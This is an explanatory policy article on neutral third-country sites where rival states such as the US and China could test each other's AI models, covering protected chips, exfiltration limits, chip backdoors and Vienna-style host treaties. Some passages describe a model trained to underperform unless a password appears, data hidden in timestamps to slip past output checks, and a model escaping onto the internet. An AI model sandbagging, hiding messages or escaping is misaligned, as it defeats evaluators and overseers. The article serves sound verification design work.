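# Neutral third-country sites for confidential AI model evaluations between rival states

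## Why does it matter where one state tests another's AI model?

A neutral site for AI evaluation would be a building in a third country where two rival states test each other's AI models under agreed rules. No such site exists yet. Researchers have proposed the idea because a test has to bring the model and the questions together on one machine, and somebody controls the room where that machine is kept.

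Suppose a company in state A has trained a model that a rival state, B, suspects could help an attacker shut down a power grid. B has written a set of questions to find out. A is the owner state and B is the tester state. If the test runs on a machine in a third state, H, then H is the host state. In a reciprocal deal, B's models would go through the same procedure with the roles exchanged, but the problem is easier to see when only A's model is tested.

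### What each side wants to hide

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, the model weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The software that runs the model is comparatively short, and much of it is public. The weights are the expensive part, but they can be copied as easily as any other file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who leaves with that drive can run the model without A's safeguards or retrain it for other purposes, and A has no way to recall it.

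In an evaluation, the tester gives the model tasks and scores the results. B might ask the model to find a flaw in control software and then write a program that exploits it. A scoring program counts the successes, and B compares the count with a level it considers dangerous. One pass through the questions is rarely enough, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts. Serious testers therefore repeat tasks. They also give the model tools and try to get round its refusals. All this takes machine time, and the weights and the questions stay on the same hardware until the testing ends.

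B has two reasons to hide its questions from A. If A sees them beforehand, it can train the model to fail those tasks while keeping the ability to do them, and the test no longer measures what the model can do. A can also learn from the questions what B knows. For example, a task built around a flaw in one make of industrial controller reveals that B knows about the flaw.

The second worry already shapes policy inside the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 under which national security agencies assess the cyber abilities of the most advanced models. The benchmark will be classified because published thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. In an earlier example, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the US national laboratories have tested models from the American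 company Anthropic for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. In both cases the developer and the tester are under the same government, so a secure room belonging to that government is enough, but A and B have no such room.

A worries about its model's answers as well as the file of weights, because a competitor can collect the answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models; China called the accusation "groundless". An owner state that fears distillation will want to limit how much of the model's output the tester reads. This fear explains the interest in confidential evaluations, which release an agreed result and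 keep the weights and the questions secret.

None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights, because B can download it and test it at home. Almost all of China's models are open, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Between the US and China, the fear of theft would therefore, for now, mostly concern American weights and any models Chinese developers have not released.

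### What a protected chip can do, and what it can't

On an ordinary server, the person who administers the machine can read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip meant to prevent that. With attestation, a signed statement by the chip about the code it is running, it would let A and B use a machine that neither fully trusts. The procedure goes roughly like this:

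1. A and B agree on the exact program that will run the test. Each reads it and computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. The machine loads the program into the protected area. The chip encrypts whatever passes from this area to the memory outside, with a key that stays in the chip, so the administrator sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip computes the fingerprint of the program it has loaded. It signs this fingerprint, together with a random number that A and B have just supplied, using a secret key tied to that chip. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one.
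4. A and B check the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compare the fingerprint with their own.
5. If everything matches, A sends the key that unlocks its encrypted weights, and B sends the key that unlocks its questions. Both keys travel over encrypted connections that end inside the protected area.
6. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases the rest.

A large model needs many chips at once, so the protection has to work on every chip and on the links between them.

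This arrangement is good at stopping a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator at a keyboard. It does much less against someone who can open the machine and has a couple of days to work on it. That person can put a device between the processor and its memory and record the traffic. They can also measure the chip's power use, which varies with the calculation it is doing, or disturb its voltage at the right moment so that it skips a check. Academic teams have made such attacks work on commercial chips, and chip makers commonly exclude at least some physical attacks from what they promise to stop.

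The signing key is the most valuable target because an attacker who extracts it can forge an attestation for a machine with no protection. State A would find the signature valid and send the attacker the decryption key for its weights.

Attestation identifies a chip and a program, but it does not normally establish which room the chip is in or who is standing beside it. Guards, cameras, seals and inspections are needed to establish that, and they depend on whoever controls the building.

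The whole procedure also relies on a certificate from the chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the best-known suppliers of such chips for data centres, are all American. A Chinese tester would have to trust that no US agency had obtained a signing key or a backdoor. Moving the machine to a neutral third country would not remove that doubt, but it would let both sides inspect the hardware on equal terms.

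### Where the machine could stand

If software cannot fully protect the secrets from whoever holds the machine, the machine's location determines who has a chance to attack it. There are four basic arrangements.

| Where the machine stands | Who holds physical control | What is exposed, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| On the owner's soil (A) | A | B's questions, to A |
| On the tester's soil (B) | B | A's weights, to B |
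| In a third country (H) | H | A's weights and B's questions, to H |
| One site in each rival state | A at one site, B at the other | Depends on whether the models or the questions travel |

Testing on A's soil is the least disruptive option because the weights stay where they are. But B has to do more than protect its questions from A. It must also verify, in a building full of A's people, that the model on the machine is the one A actually uses and not a weaker stand-in. Testing over the internet falls into the same category if A runs the servers, because B's questions still arrive on a machine that A controls, even though B's staff stay at home.

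If the test takes place on B's soil, B can keep its questions in its own vault, but A has to ship its most valuable file, the model's weights, to its main rival. A's law may forbid that. In June 2026, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount, the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. A government that restricts foreigners' use of a model would be very unlikely to approve exporting its weights. The same objection would apply, less strongly, to shipping the weights to H.

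If each rival state hosts one test site, what each state exposes depends on what crosses the border. They expose their test questions if the models stay at home, and their model weights if the models travel to the rival's site. Either way, each state holds something that belongs to the other, so fear of retaliation provides some of the protection that locks and guards would provide elsewhere. But retaliation only deters theft that the victim notices, and copying can be hard to notice because the original file stays in place.

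Testing in a third country keeps each rival's secret out of the other's buildings, but it puts both secrets in the hands of the host state, H. H might be honest, but it might also copy the weights for itself or secretly work for A or B, or its courts might order someone to hand the weights over. The rivals would be replacing a known adversary with a host whose conduct they have to predict. The case for a neutral site therefore depends on how well law, engineering and H's own interests can restrain H.

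### Where the politics stood in December 2026

The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, so they are the obvious candidates for A and B. Their governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and accounts of what went wrong differ. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society blames generalist staffing for the channel's failure to survive the change of US administration. Both accounts suggest that a future testing arrangement would need participants who understand the tests.

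Talks revived after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. In September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Two months later the governments had still not published a threshold for using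 the channel or named who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column on what the dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as scheduled for that month.

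As of early December 2026, the US and China appear to have no agreement on testing each other's models or on a venue for doing so. Neither Xinhua's September list nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes one. The closest item is on the expected American agenda, where Bessent included checks on advanced systems before release. EconoTimes observed that the Chinese summary did not list these checks, and they could mean only that each country would check its own models.

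Some supporters of the talks, including MacCarthy and Schonander, want the two governments to share testing methods but not to bargain over commitments yet, and would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. A neutral site almost by definition involves a bargain. Its defenders could correctly reply that a confidential evaluation gives China a test result and no use of the model, but policymakers in Washington may be hard to persuade. American chip policy may be another obstacle. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. A building in H where Chinese officials run tests on American chips would probably need an explicit exemption.

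It is also unclear who would do the testing. The main American source of civilian expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers and has no power over their release. In its briefing, Asia Society judges that China has no clearly empowered evaluator. It expects a process of at least one to two years, which might produce technical evaluation channels between expert bodies but not a single arms-control treaty. Even if H had a site ready, A and B would first have to decide which of their agencies had the authority to send in a model, write the questions and accept the result.

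## What would happen inside a neutral evaluation site?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) gives the fullest account of such a site, which it calls a "neutral mutually verified data center". A neutral body, perhaps a third state or an international institution, would run the site, ideally in a state not strongly aligned with either rival. But in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both rivals agreed, and each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that can store data, without asking the other.

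Harack and colleagues judge a neutral state to be perhaps "one of the best overall options" for such a building. They acknowledge that H could still seize the site by force, turn away people or equipment, and monitor the signals leaving it. Apart from the danger to the data inside, they doubt that hosting would give H much power over the rivals. If the rivals had several sites in different countries, a threat to close one would matter little.

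The proposed site would do more than test finished models. State A's own data centres would continually produce fingerprints of their work, and A would later bring the underlying data to the neutral site, where a program would check it against the fingerprints and the agreed rules. In a more ambitious version, the rivals would also train and run models at the site. The models would then not have to be moved for testing, and a state that quit the agreement would lose the chips it had placed abroad.

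*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a "mutually trusted data center", which both sides believe is very unlikely to leak. It could be newly built in a neutral country. Its main purpose would be to repeat parts of a training run to check that a state has described the run honestly, but it could also be used for model evaluations. The paper proposes combining better chip security with a limit on outgoing data and staff who live on site and have little outside contact.

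*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller arrangement, "trusted clusters" of chips that both sides can physically secure, and lists them as an open engineering problem. It also shows that a test alone would not be enough, because B would have to verify that A's declared models are what A says they are, that the test results are genuine, and that A has no undeclared computing. A neutral site deals mainly with the test results, and B would learn nothing there about a model that A never declared.

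### One session, step by step

In B's power-grid test, joint teams from A and B work inside the site, H's police guard the fence, and H's utility supplies the electricity. None of these researchers gives a full timetable for such a test, but their proposals can be combined into six steps.

| Step | What A can see or touch | What B can see or touch | What H can see or touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the test code | The shared program, but not B's questions | The shared program, but not A's weights | Nothing, unless A and B share the program |
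| 2. Bring in the files | Its own drive and key; B's drive only in encrypted form | Its own drive and key; A's drive only in encrypted form | Both drives at the border, in encrypted form |
| 3. Confirm the model | Its own weights at home; both fingerprints | Both fingerprints; the inspected machines in A's data centre | Nothing of value |
| 4. Run the test | The locked machines and their alarms | The locked machines and their alarms | Power use, heat, the length of the run, cables outside the fence |
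| 5. Release the result | The agreed result | The same result at the same moment | The result if it is public; otherwise, that a message left |
| 6. Erase the rest | The wiping of the machines and destruction of the drives | The same | Whatever leaves as waste |

The table describes a site that works as intended, but agreeing on the code may take longer than the test itself. A will worry that B's hidden questions have a second purpose, such as finding out whether A uses a particular training technique. B can't reassure A by revealing everything, because that would spoil the test. A can always refuse a test, so Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to propose one test after another, and they say they don't know where this would end.

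One proposal is to use open tests to check the hidden ones. For example, A and B could first run B's questions on several published models whose hacking skills both sides know. If the models that are better at hacking score higher, the questions probably measure hacking. That would reassure A about the questions' main purpose but wouldn't rule out a few odd ones among the thousands.

Harack and colleagues describe delivery to an air-gapped site, one with no connection to any outside network. A courier carries A's encrypted weights on a drive, and the key travels separately. A can also encrypt that key so that only one particular machine at the site can decrypt it. A thief who takes the drive at H's airport then can't read the weights. The arrangement depends on the secret key inside that machine, which should never leave the building.

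B must then make sure that A has brought the right model. Scher and Thiergart propose that protected chips in A's own data centre compute and sign a fingerprint of the weights and the code that runs them. The machine at the neutral site does the same, and B compares the two fingerprints without seeing the weights. But the first fingerprint is computed on A's soil, so B has to trust the chips there too. Harack and colleagues therefore assume two jointly inspected data centres, one in A and one on neutral territory. Even with a neutral site, then, A must admit foreign inspectors to its own territory, and its government may object to this more than to any other part of the deal.

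The match also no longer holds once A updates the model. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. A signed record of every change could show that the new version differs only slightly from the tested one, but they estimate that such a record is one to three years away.

A could still cheat even if the fingerprint matches. It could train the model it uses to perform badly unless the question contains a password, then bring that same model to the site. Harack and colleagues think finding the password might require inspecting A's training code, which A may guard as closely as the weights.

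Running a model with a terabyte of weights would take at least thirteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. In 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart, the H100's protected mode worked only on single chips. Nvidia has advertised that the next generation, Blackwell, can protect large clusters at nearly full speed. The model can't use the internet during the test, because it could send data out or fetch help. For the power-grid test, B would have to bring a simulated grid and install it on the machines beside the model.

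A fixed list of questions suits this arrangement best. Good testers, though, often change their questions after reading the answers, retrain the model a little, or look at its internal calculations. Scher and Thiergart think that human inspectors inside a trusted site may suit such work better than a locked program. But nobody can wipe an inspector's memory. Harack and colleagues consider barring inspectors from working for any state or leading AI firm for some years afterwards. They also describe a more extreme option, keeping inspectors in isolation for years, but call it unworkable in most cases.

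Scher and Thiergart also suggest an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two states would build together to query the model being evaluated and report only a verdict. Late-2026 models can probably do much of that work. It would be harder to convince both governments that the bot has no hidden loyalty.

When the run ends, A and B receive the agreed result. It could be a single yes or no on whether the model reached the level that B considers dangerous. Harack and colleagues would let human inspectors send out just one such bit for each judgement. They leave open how to send it, but mention a flag visible from far outside the building. One bit protects A well, but if the answer looks wrong, B can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or a software fault stopped every attempt. A and B would be wise to include some easy tasks that any working model can solve, and to release the score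 on those tasks too.

The site then erases the weights, the questions and the model's answers. AI chips fail often, and broken parts need the same care. Harack and colleagues propose that an inspector watch each replacement. The safest rule would be to let no drive or chip leave the site intact.

The right to wipe everything in an emergency needs its own rule. The weights and questions at the site are copies, so both sides would still have the originals after a wipe. A could wipe everything when a test was going badly and say that it had seen an intruder. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. A and B could similarly agree that a test wiped by A counts as failed unless A repeats it within, say, two weeks.

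### How much data may leave

The limit on outgoing data, which Scher and Thiergart take from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, works because models are large. The time a thief would need to send out the trillion-weight model is its size, one terabyte or 8 trillion bits, divided by the speed of the link. B's test material is far smaller. A thousand tasks of 10 kilobytes each, or roughly three pages of text, come to 10 megabytes.

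| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to leak the weights (1 terabyte) | Time to leak the questions (10 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Less than a tenth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 80 seconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | 22 hours |

At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, a thief could copy the whole model within a single night shift. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take three months. A two-week session at that speed lets out about 15 per cent of the weights, and the thief could collect the rest in later sessions if A brought the same model again. If a slightly worse copy is good enough, the thief could also round each weight to half a byte, which would halve the time needed to copy the weights. The agreement should therefore cap the total amount of data that leaves over the life of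 a model as well as the speed of the link.

Limiting the transmission speed does very little for B. Even at 1 kilobit per second, all the questions would leave the site within a day, and a sentence describing an unknown flaw in a grid controller would take about a second. B needs to control what each message contains. A score rounded to a whole per cent, for instance, has only 101 possible values and fits into 7 bits. Harack and colleagues warn that a sender can hide data in timestamps or the last digits of numbers, where people expect noise, so the message should have a fixed length and no spare digits, and leave at a fixed time.

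Cameras make it harder to keep the model inside the site. A and B will want to watch from home, but a single video stream of 4 megabits per second could carry the whole model out in 23 days. Harack and colleagues note that an air-gapped building is hard to monitor from outside because monitoring requires information to leave. A and B could keep the recordings inside and have their own teams watch them there, but then each government would depend on what its team reports.

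The data limit covers only what leaves by cable. A person with a drive in a coat pocket could carry out in a minute what the slow link would take three months to send, so a strict limit is only worth having if the search at the door is equally strict.

### Chips that neither side can check

The hardest problem in these proposals is inspecting the AI chip. A and B can inspect walls, cables and source code together, but a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no method that images them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors could photograph each layer and strip it off to reach the next, but the chip would be unusable afterwards, and it is unclear whether the method would work on such a chip.

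Sampling doesn't solve this, because no known test proves that two chips are identical. Suppose A and B buy a thousand chips, pick fifty at random and take them apart. If one chip in the thousand has a backdoor, they have a 5 per cent chance of picking it, and they would still have to recognise the alteration. One bad chip may be enough if it can read the unencrypted data that the other chips share.

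Building the chips together would be better in principle, but the leading designers and factories depend on their trade secrets, and their governments would resist letting a rival watch. Older, simpler chips are easier to check but much slower. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel all handle parts of the hardware, and any of them could introduce a weakness, knowingly or not.

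How much a backdoor matters depends on its purpose. One that steals weights must still get them out of the site, so a tight limit on outgoing data makes it much less useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest that several layers of ordinary security might suffice even with untrustworthy AI chips, which is plausible for this kind of threat. But a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop a backdoor that falsifies the result, because changing a single bit can be enough to report a dangerous model as safe.

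Harack and colleagues raise the idea of installing network equipment designed separately by each side, with an alarm that goes off when the outputs differ. A and B might extend this to the test itself and run it once on American chips and once on Chinese ones. Small numerical differences would make the answers vary slightly, so A and B would compare scores rather than exact text. The drawback is that A's weights would be on two sets of suspect hardware.

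Harack and colleagues also quantify the benefit of separate safeguards. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 1 per cent, but only if the safeguards are independent. If the same guards watch the door and maintain the cameras, an attacker can defeat both safeguards by bribing them.

There is no proven design for the rest of the building either. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be safe against a serious attack by a capable state, and that making one safe would take years of intense work. Joint inspection makes the task harder because it brings the rival's engineers inside.

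### How long it might take

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a mutually trusted data centre for evaluations is one to six years away. They rate its feasibility as "medium", meaning that it needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their figures.

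Harack and colleagues think that builders could start on such a site at once. They estimate that a "crash program" could make a small number of important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that stronger systems covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. Both estimates are for the whole verification scheme, and their main condition is that the neutral site can be built. The researchers say it is not yet fully clear whether anyone can build it, or how soon.

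A more recent survey, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), gives some reason to think that a single site is easier than a worldwide scheme. It rates twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for verifying treaties are the least mature, such as on-chip meters that count calculations and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. A test of one finished model could do without them, and a site with a few dozen chips wouldn't have to wait for new hardware to spread around the world. It would still need chips that both sides accept, and American ones might need an export licence.

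Ansari also argues that governments should ask for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. That standard is sensible for catching a state that breaks a treaty, but it is less reassuring for A, because by the time A finds a broken seal, the weights may already be on another drive.

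## What does a host-country agreement on the Vienna pattern protect?

During B's power-grid test, H's police stand at the fence and H's utility supplies the electricity. A host-country agreement, which is a treaty between a state and a body based on its soil, would determine how much closer H's people may come. Austria has such treaties with two nuclear bodies in Vienna. One, signed in 1957, is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. The other, signed in 1997, is with the commission preparing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), a body meant to detect nuclear test explosions.

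The older treaty is the first text in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). The newer one is the CTBTO's *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* and Austria. The IAEA's index of its agreements lists amendments and additions up to 1999, so anyone drafting a new treaty should check the current wording as well as the original.

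At an AI site, the site authority would take the place of the nuclear body, owning or running the building and holding its immunities. The Vienna clauses are a realistic place to start because Austria has given similar terms to much smaller institutions, including an Interpol anti-corruption academy whose seat agreement the Austrian Parliament has published.

### Doors, files and machines

The central protection is inviolability, the rule that host officials may not enter premises or touch archives without consent. Under section 9 of the IAEA agreement, Austrian officials may enter the headquarters on duty only if the agency's Director General agrees and approves the conditions. Nobody may serve court papers or seize private property there without the same consent. Section 16 of the CTBTO agreement gives the power to consent to the commission's Executive Secretary. At a neutral site, police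 would need consent to enter even with a valid search warrant.

In Vienna, though, one person can let that officer in. The head of a site authority would live in H, perhaps with a family there, and H could put pressure on them. A and B should therefore require their own written consent for entry, as well as the head's. Both nuclear bodies can also waive their immunity from legal process in a particular case. A wouldn't want an official to do that for a machine that holds its weights, so waivers should require the same consent.

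The archives clause needs more work. IAEA archives are inviolable wherever they are, and the definition covers material the agency holds as well as material it owns. This would help A, because A would own the weights and the site authority would only hold them. But the definition dates from 1957, and its examples are documents, pictures, films and sound recordings. The CTBTO agreement protects "archives, records, and documents" and defines none of them. A lawyer could argue, probably successfully, that a file of a trillion numbers is a record. It would be safer for the treaty to name the weights, the questions, the model's answers, the keys and the logs, and any copy or part of them.

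The 1957 IAEA agreement is the better model for protecting machines. Its Section 20 protects IAEA property, wherever it is, from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, even by an act of parliament. "Property" again includes things the agency holds but does not own. The CTBTO agreement protects the commission's property from legal process everywhere, but its explicit ban on searches covers only the seat, the property on it and the commission's means of transport. A crate of AI chips in a cargo shed at Vienna airport might fall outside that ban. A and B should copy the 1957 clause and add that H may not copy data, open a casing or measure the signals a machine gives off.

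### Getting chips in and messages out

Under sections 10 and 11 of the CTBTO agreement, the commission can acquire computers and other equipment from any source, subject to Austrian standards and international practice. It can also import and re-export whatever it considers necessary for its official work "without restrictions". If H's agreement had the same clause, each rival could bring its own choice of chips to the site and take them home again. H's customs office couldn't block them for lack of an import licence, although an American chip would still need any licence American law required.

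The clause doesn't specifically forbid customs officers to open or X-ray a crate. This hardly matters for most office equipment, but an officer left alone with a server for a few hours might be able to hide a device inside it. The treaty should rule out any examination, and people from both A and B should stay with the crate from the aircraft to the machine hall.

A's encrypted drive could travel in a sealed bag. Both Vienna agreements give the body's couriers and bags the same privileges as diplomatic ones, so host officials may not open the bags. These privileges belong to the body and would not cover a company engineer carrying the drive in her hand luggage. Either the site authority should send its own courier to collect the drive, or A should use its embassy's bag.

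Both agreements also forbid Austria to intercept the body's official communications and allow the body to use codes. The 1997 text mentions computer-based communications and encryption. The right to encrypt matters more than the ban on interception, because encryption protects a message even if the host breaks its promise and listens. Neither clause mentions what the host could learn from the site's power use or stray radio signals. Those aren't communications in the ordinary sense, so they need a separate clause.

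The machines can be in a different place from the offices. Section 5 of the IAEA agreement and section 12 of the CTBTO agreement permit technical facilities of any type, and Austria can add outlying premises to the protected seat through a further agreement. A site authority could keep a small office in the capital and put its machine hall near a power station.

In return, the body must agree safeguards with the Austrian authorities for any facility that might endanger health, safety or property. A data centre has batteries and diesel tanks, and H could reasonably want a say in how the site stores them. But H might also argue that a model able to attack power grids is a danger to property, and ask to help guard it. A and B could prevent this by listing the hazards the clause covers, such as fire, fuel, noise and waste water.

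### Whose law applies inside

The IAEA's headquarters remains Austrian territory, although the 1957 agreement recognises its "extraterritoriality". Under both agreements, Austrian law applies inside and Austrian courts have jurisdiction unless the agreement provides otherwise, so a theft in the corridor is a crime under Austrian law.

The main exception to Austrian law inside the seat is that each body may make regulations necessary for its work. An Austrian law that conflicts with a valid regulation doesn't apply there. If Austria disputes the regulation, the two sides go to arbitration. Until they settle the matter, the regulation prevails wherever the body claims a conflict.

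Suppose H passes a law requiring every data centre to give the interior ministry a copy of its encryption keys. The site authority already has a regulation that no key may leave the machine hall. The authority tells H that the two conflict, and from then on the law has no effect inside the site. H can challenge the regulation before a tribunal, but it can't lawfully ask for a key until it wins, and by then A would have had months to remove its model.

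The regulation applies only within the seat, so it wouldn't protect keys or plans in a contractor's office across town. It also can't stop H from reasonably applying fire and sanitary rules. And H could argue that a particular regulation isn't necessary for the site's work. A and B could avoid most of that argument by writing the main regulations before the site opens and attaching them to the treaty, so that H accepts them when it signs.

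The IAEA agreement also has a clause for Austria's own security. If Austria believes it must take precautions that affect the agreement, it has to approach the agency, and the two decide on the measures together. The CTBTO agreement has no such clause, but a host with a dangerous model on its territory would probably ask for one. A and B could accept the 1957 IAEA clause because H can't act on it alone, but they should refuse any version that lets H decide for itself when its security is at risk.

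### How the host's people still get in

Even if H keeps every promise, the Vienna rules bring some of its people into the building or close to it.

| Opening | Rule in Vienna | Risk at an evaluation site | Tighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | CTBTO: officials may presume consent in a fire or life-threatening emergency, but must leave when asked | A false alarm brings strangers into the machine hall | A and B supply the fire crew; machines erase their keys if an outsider enters |
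| Utility repairs | Both: the body must arrange access for crews who repair pipes and cables | A device on a cable records the machines' power use | H's pipes and cables end at the fence; site staff do the work inside |
| Building work | CTBTO: an Austrian company adapts the building before the commission moves in | Builders hide devices in the walls | H hands over bare land; A and B build together |
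| Police | Both: Austrian police guard the boundary, and come inside if the body asks | H learns the guards' routines and records every visitor | Police stay outside the fence; only A and B together can invite them in |
| Local staff | Both: Austrian nationals have weaker immunities than foreign staff | H puts pressure on its own citizens | No H nationals in the machine hall |
| Arrests | Both: the body must not shelter people who are avoiding arrest | H arrests an engineer who holds a key | A and B each hold half of every key |

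A and B could ask H to return to the older rule in the 1957 agreement, which does not presume consent in a fire. But a host is unlikely to let a building burn beside its citizens' homes while it waits for permission. It would be more practical to design the hall on the assumption that firefighters will enter one day. The machines could lose power and erase their keys as soon as anyone broke the inner door, and A and B could scrap any machine that an outsider might have touched.

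Building work is probably the most serious gap in protection, because it is done before the body has anything to protect. Under an annex to the CTBTO agreement, a company called IAKW-AG carried out the first alterations after consulting the commission, and Austria paid up to 30 million schillings, or about 2.2 million euros. The work had to take account of the commission's security requirements, so the host's builders would have known about them. Austria also remained responsible for repairing faulty construction later. These terms are generous for an organisation that needs offices, but for an evaluation site the security risk would outweigh the savings.

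The table simplifies the rules for Austrian staff. An Austrian who works for the CTBTO commission has immunity for what she says and does in her job, and keeps it after she leaves. But she lacks her foreign colleagues' protection against seizure and inspection of baggage, and she doesn't get diplomatic status if she is promoted. H could search such an employee's bag at the tram stop. The IAEA agreement is vaguer and gives Austrian citizens immunities only as far as international law "as accepted by the Government" recognises them. Neither agreement counts locally recruited people on hourly wages as officials, and at an evaluation site these might include the cleaners.

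The CTBTO commission has to consult the Austrian government when it prepares its security rules. A site authority should limit that duty to the fence and the roads outside, because H's police need to know which gate an ambulance will use but not where the cameras are.

Austria might be reluctant to tighten these clauses, because both nuclear bodies are entitled to any better terms it gives another intergovernmental organisation. If the site authority were such an organisation and Austria gave up emergency entry there, Austria would have to offer the CTBTO commission the same. It might then need another way to protect the people in an office tower. Switzerland or Singapore might face similar demands from the organisations they host, whether or not their treaties contain the same promise.

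### Seibersdorf, a laboratory on host soil

Austria has hosted sensitive technical work under these rules for decades. The IAEA set up its first laboratory in 1959 in the basement of its headquarters. According to an IAEA brochure, the laboratories moved in 1962 to land beside Austria's nuclear research centre near Seibersdorf, about 35 kilometres from Vienna. Two of the laboratories there now work on nuclear verification, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*. Reuters' *IAEA labs do the meticulous, unsung work behind nuclear inspections* (2018) reported that their samples have come from countries including Iran.

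An inspector wipes a surface inside a nuclear plant with a piece of cotton and seals it in a bag. Laboratory staff screen the bag for radioactivity and replace its identifying details with a code. The analysts receive a container with a barcode and a list of measurements to make. They might find traces of enriched uranium, but they can't tell from the label which country the traces came from. Evaluators in the IAEA's Department of Safeguards then compare the results with what the state has declared.

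*The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reported that Seibersdorf could analyse no more than 20 per cent of the swipes and other environmental samples. The rest went to a network that then had 25 laboratories in twelve member states and the European Commission. Some of these laboratories belong to governments with a strong interest in the results, so the codes protect the samples there as well.

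Codes would protect an AI model less than they protect a sample at Seibersdorf. If only A and B use the site, a technician has an even chance of guessing whose model is on the machine, and could probably find out by asking it a few questions. A thief could also use a stolen model without knowing its origin, whereas a measurement stolen from Seibersdorf is useful only if the thief knows where the sample came from.

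The site could still use the idea to hide its schedule. A and B could run published models on most days and a secret model on a few, with a coded number for each job. A technician working for H, or someone monitoring the power line, would then find it harder to tell which runs are worth attacking.

Austria asked for more access because it was hosting this work. Its separate treaty with the IAEA on the laboratories, reproduced in the agency's *The Text of an Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1990), took effect in 1985, 23 years after the move. The treaty makes Seibersdorf part of the protected headquarters, but either side can request a joint inspection tour, and Austrian experts may take part in the agency's regular inspections. If the IAEA can't control an incident that puts people or property in grave and imminent danger, Austrian officials may enter. Austrian courts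 handle claims for nuclear damage under Austrian law, and Austria guarantees that victims receive compensation.

H would probably make similar requests. The rule on damages is the easiest to accept because it puts only money at risk. A and B could allow tours of the batteries, generators and cooling plant on days when the machines hold no secrets. They should resist emergency entry. If H fears a model might escape onto the internet, it could instead have the right to cut every cable at the fence, and the site authority could be required to shut down the machines. That would deal with the danger without letting anyone near the weights.

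Seibersdorf is good evidence that a small state will host confidential work for governments that distrust one another, but weaker evidence that the host would not try to copy an AI model. Austria would gain little from measuring the uranium on a cloth from Iran, but almost any government could use a copy of a leading model.

### Taking the host to arbitration

If Austria and one of the nuclear bodies can't settle a dispute, they refer it to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third. Under the 1957 agreement, if the first two can't agree on a third within six months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to choose. But the agreement makes no provision for a government that refuses to name its own arbitrator.

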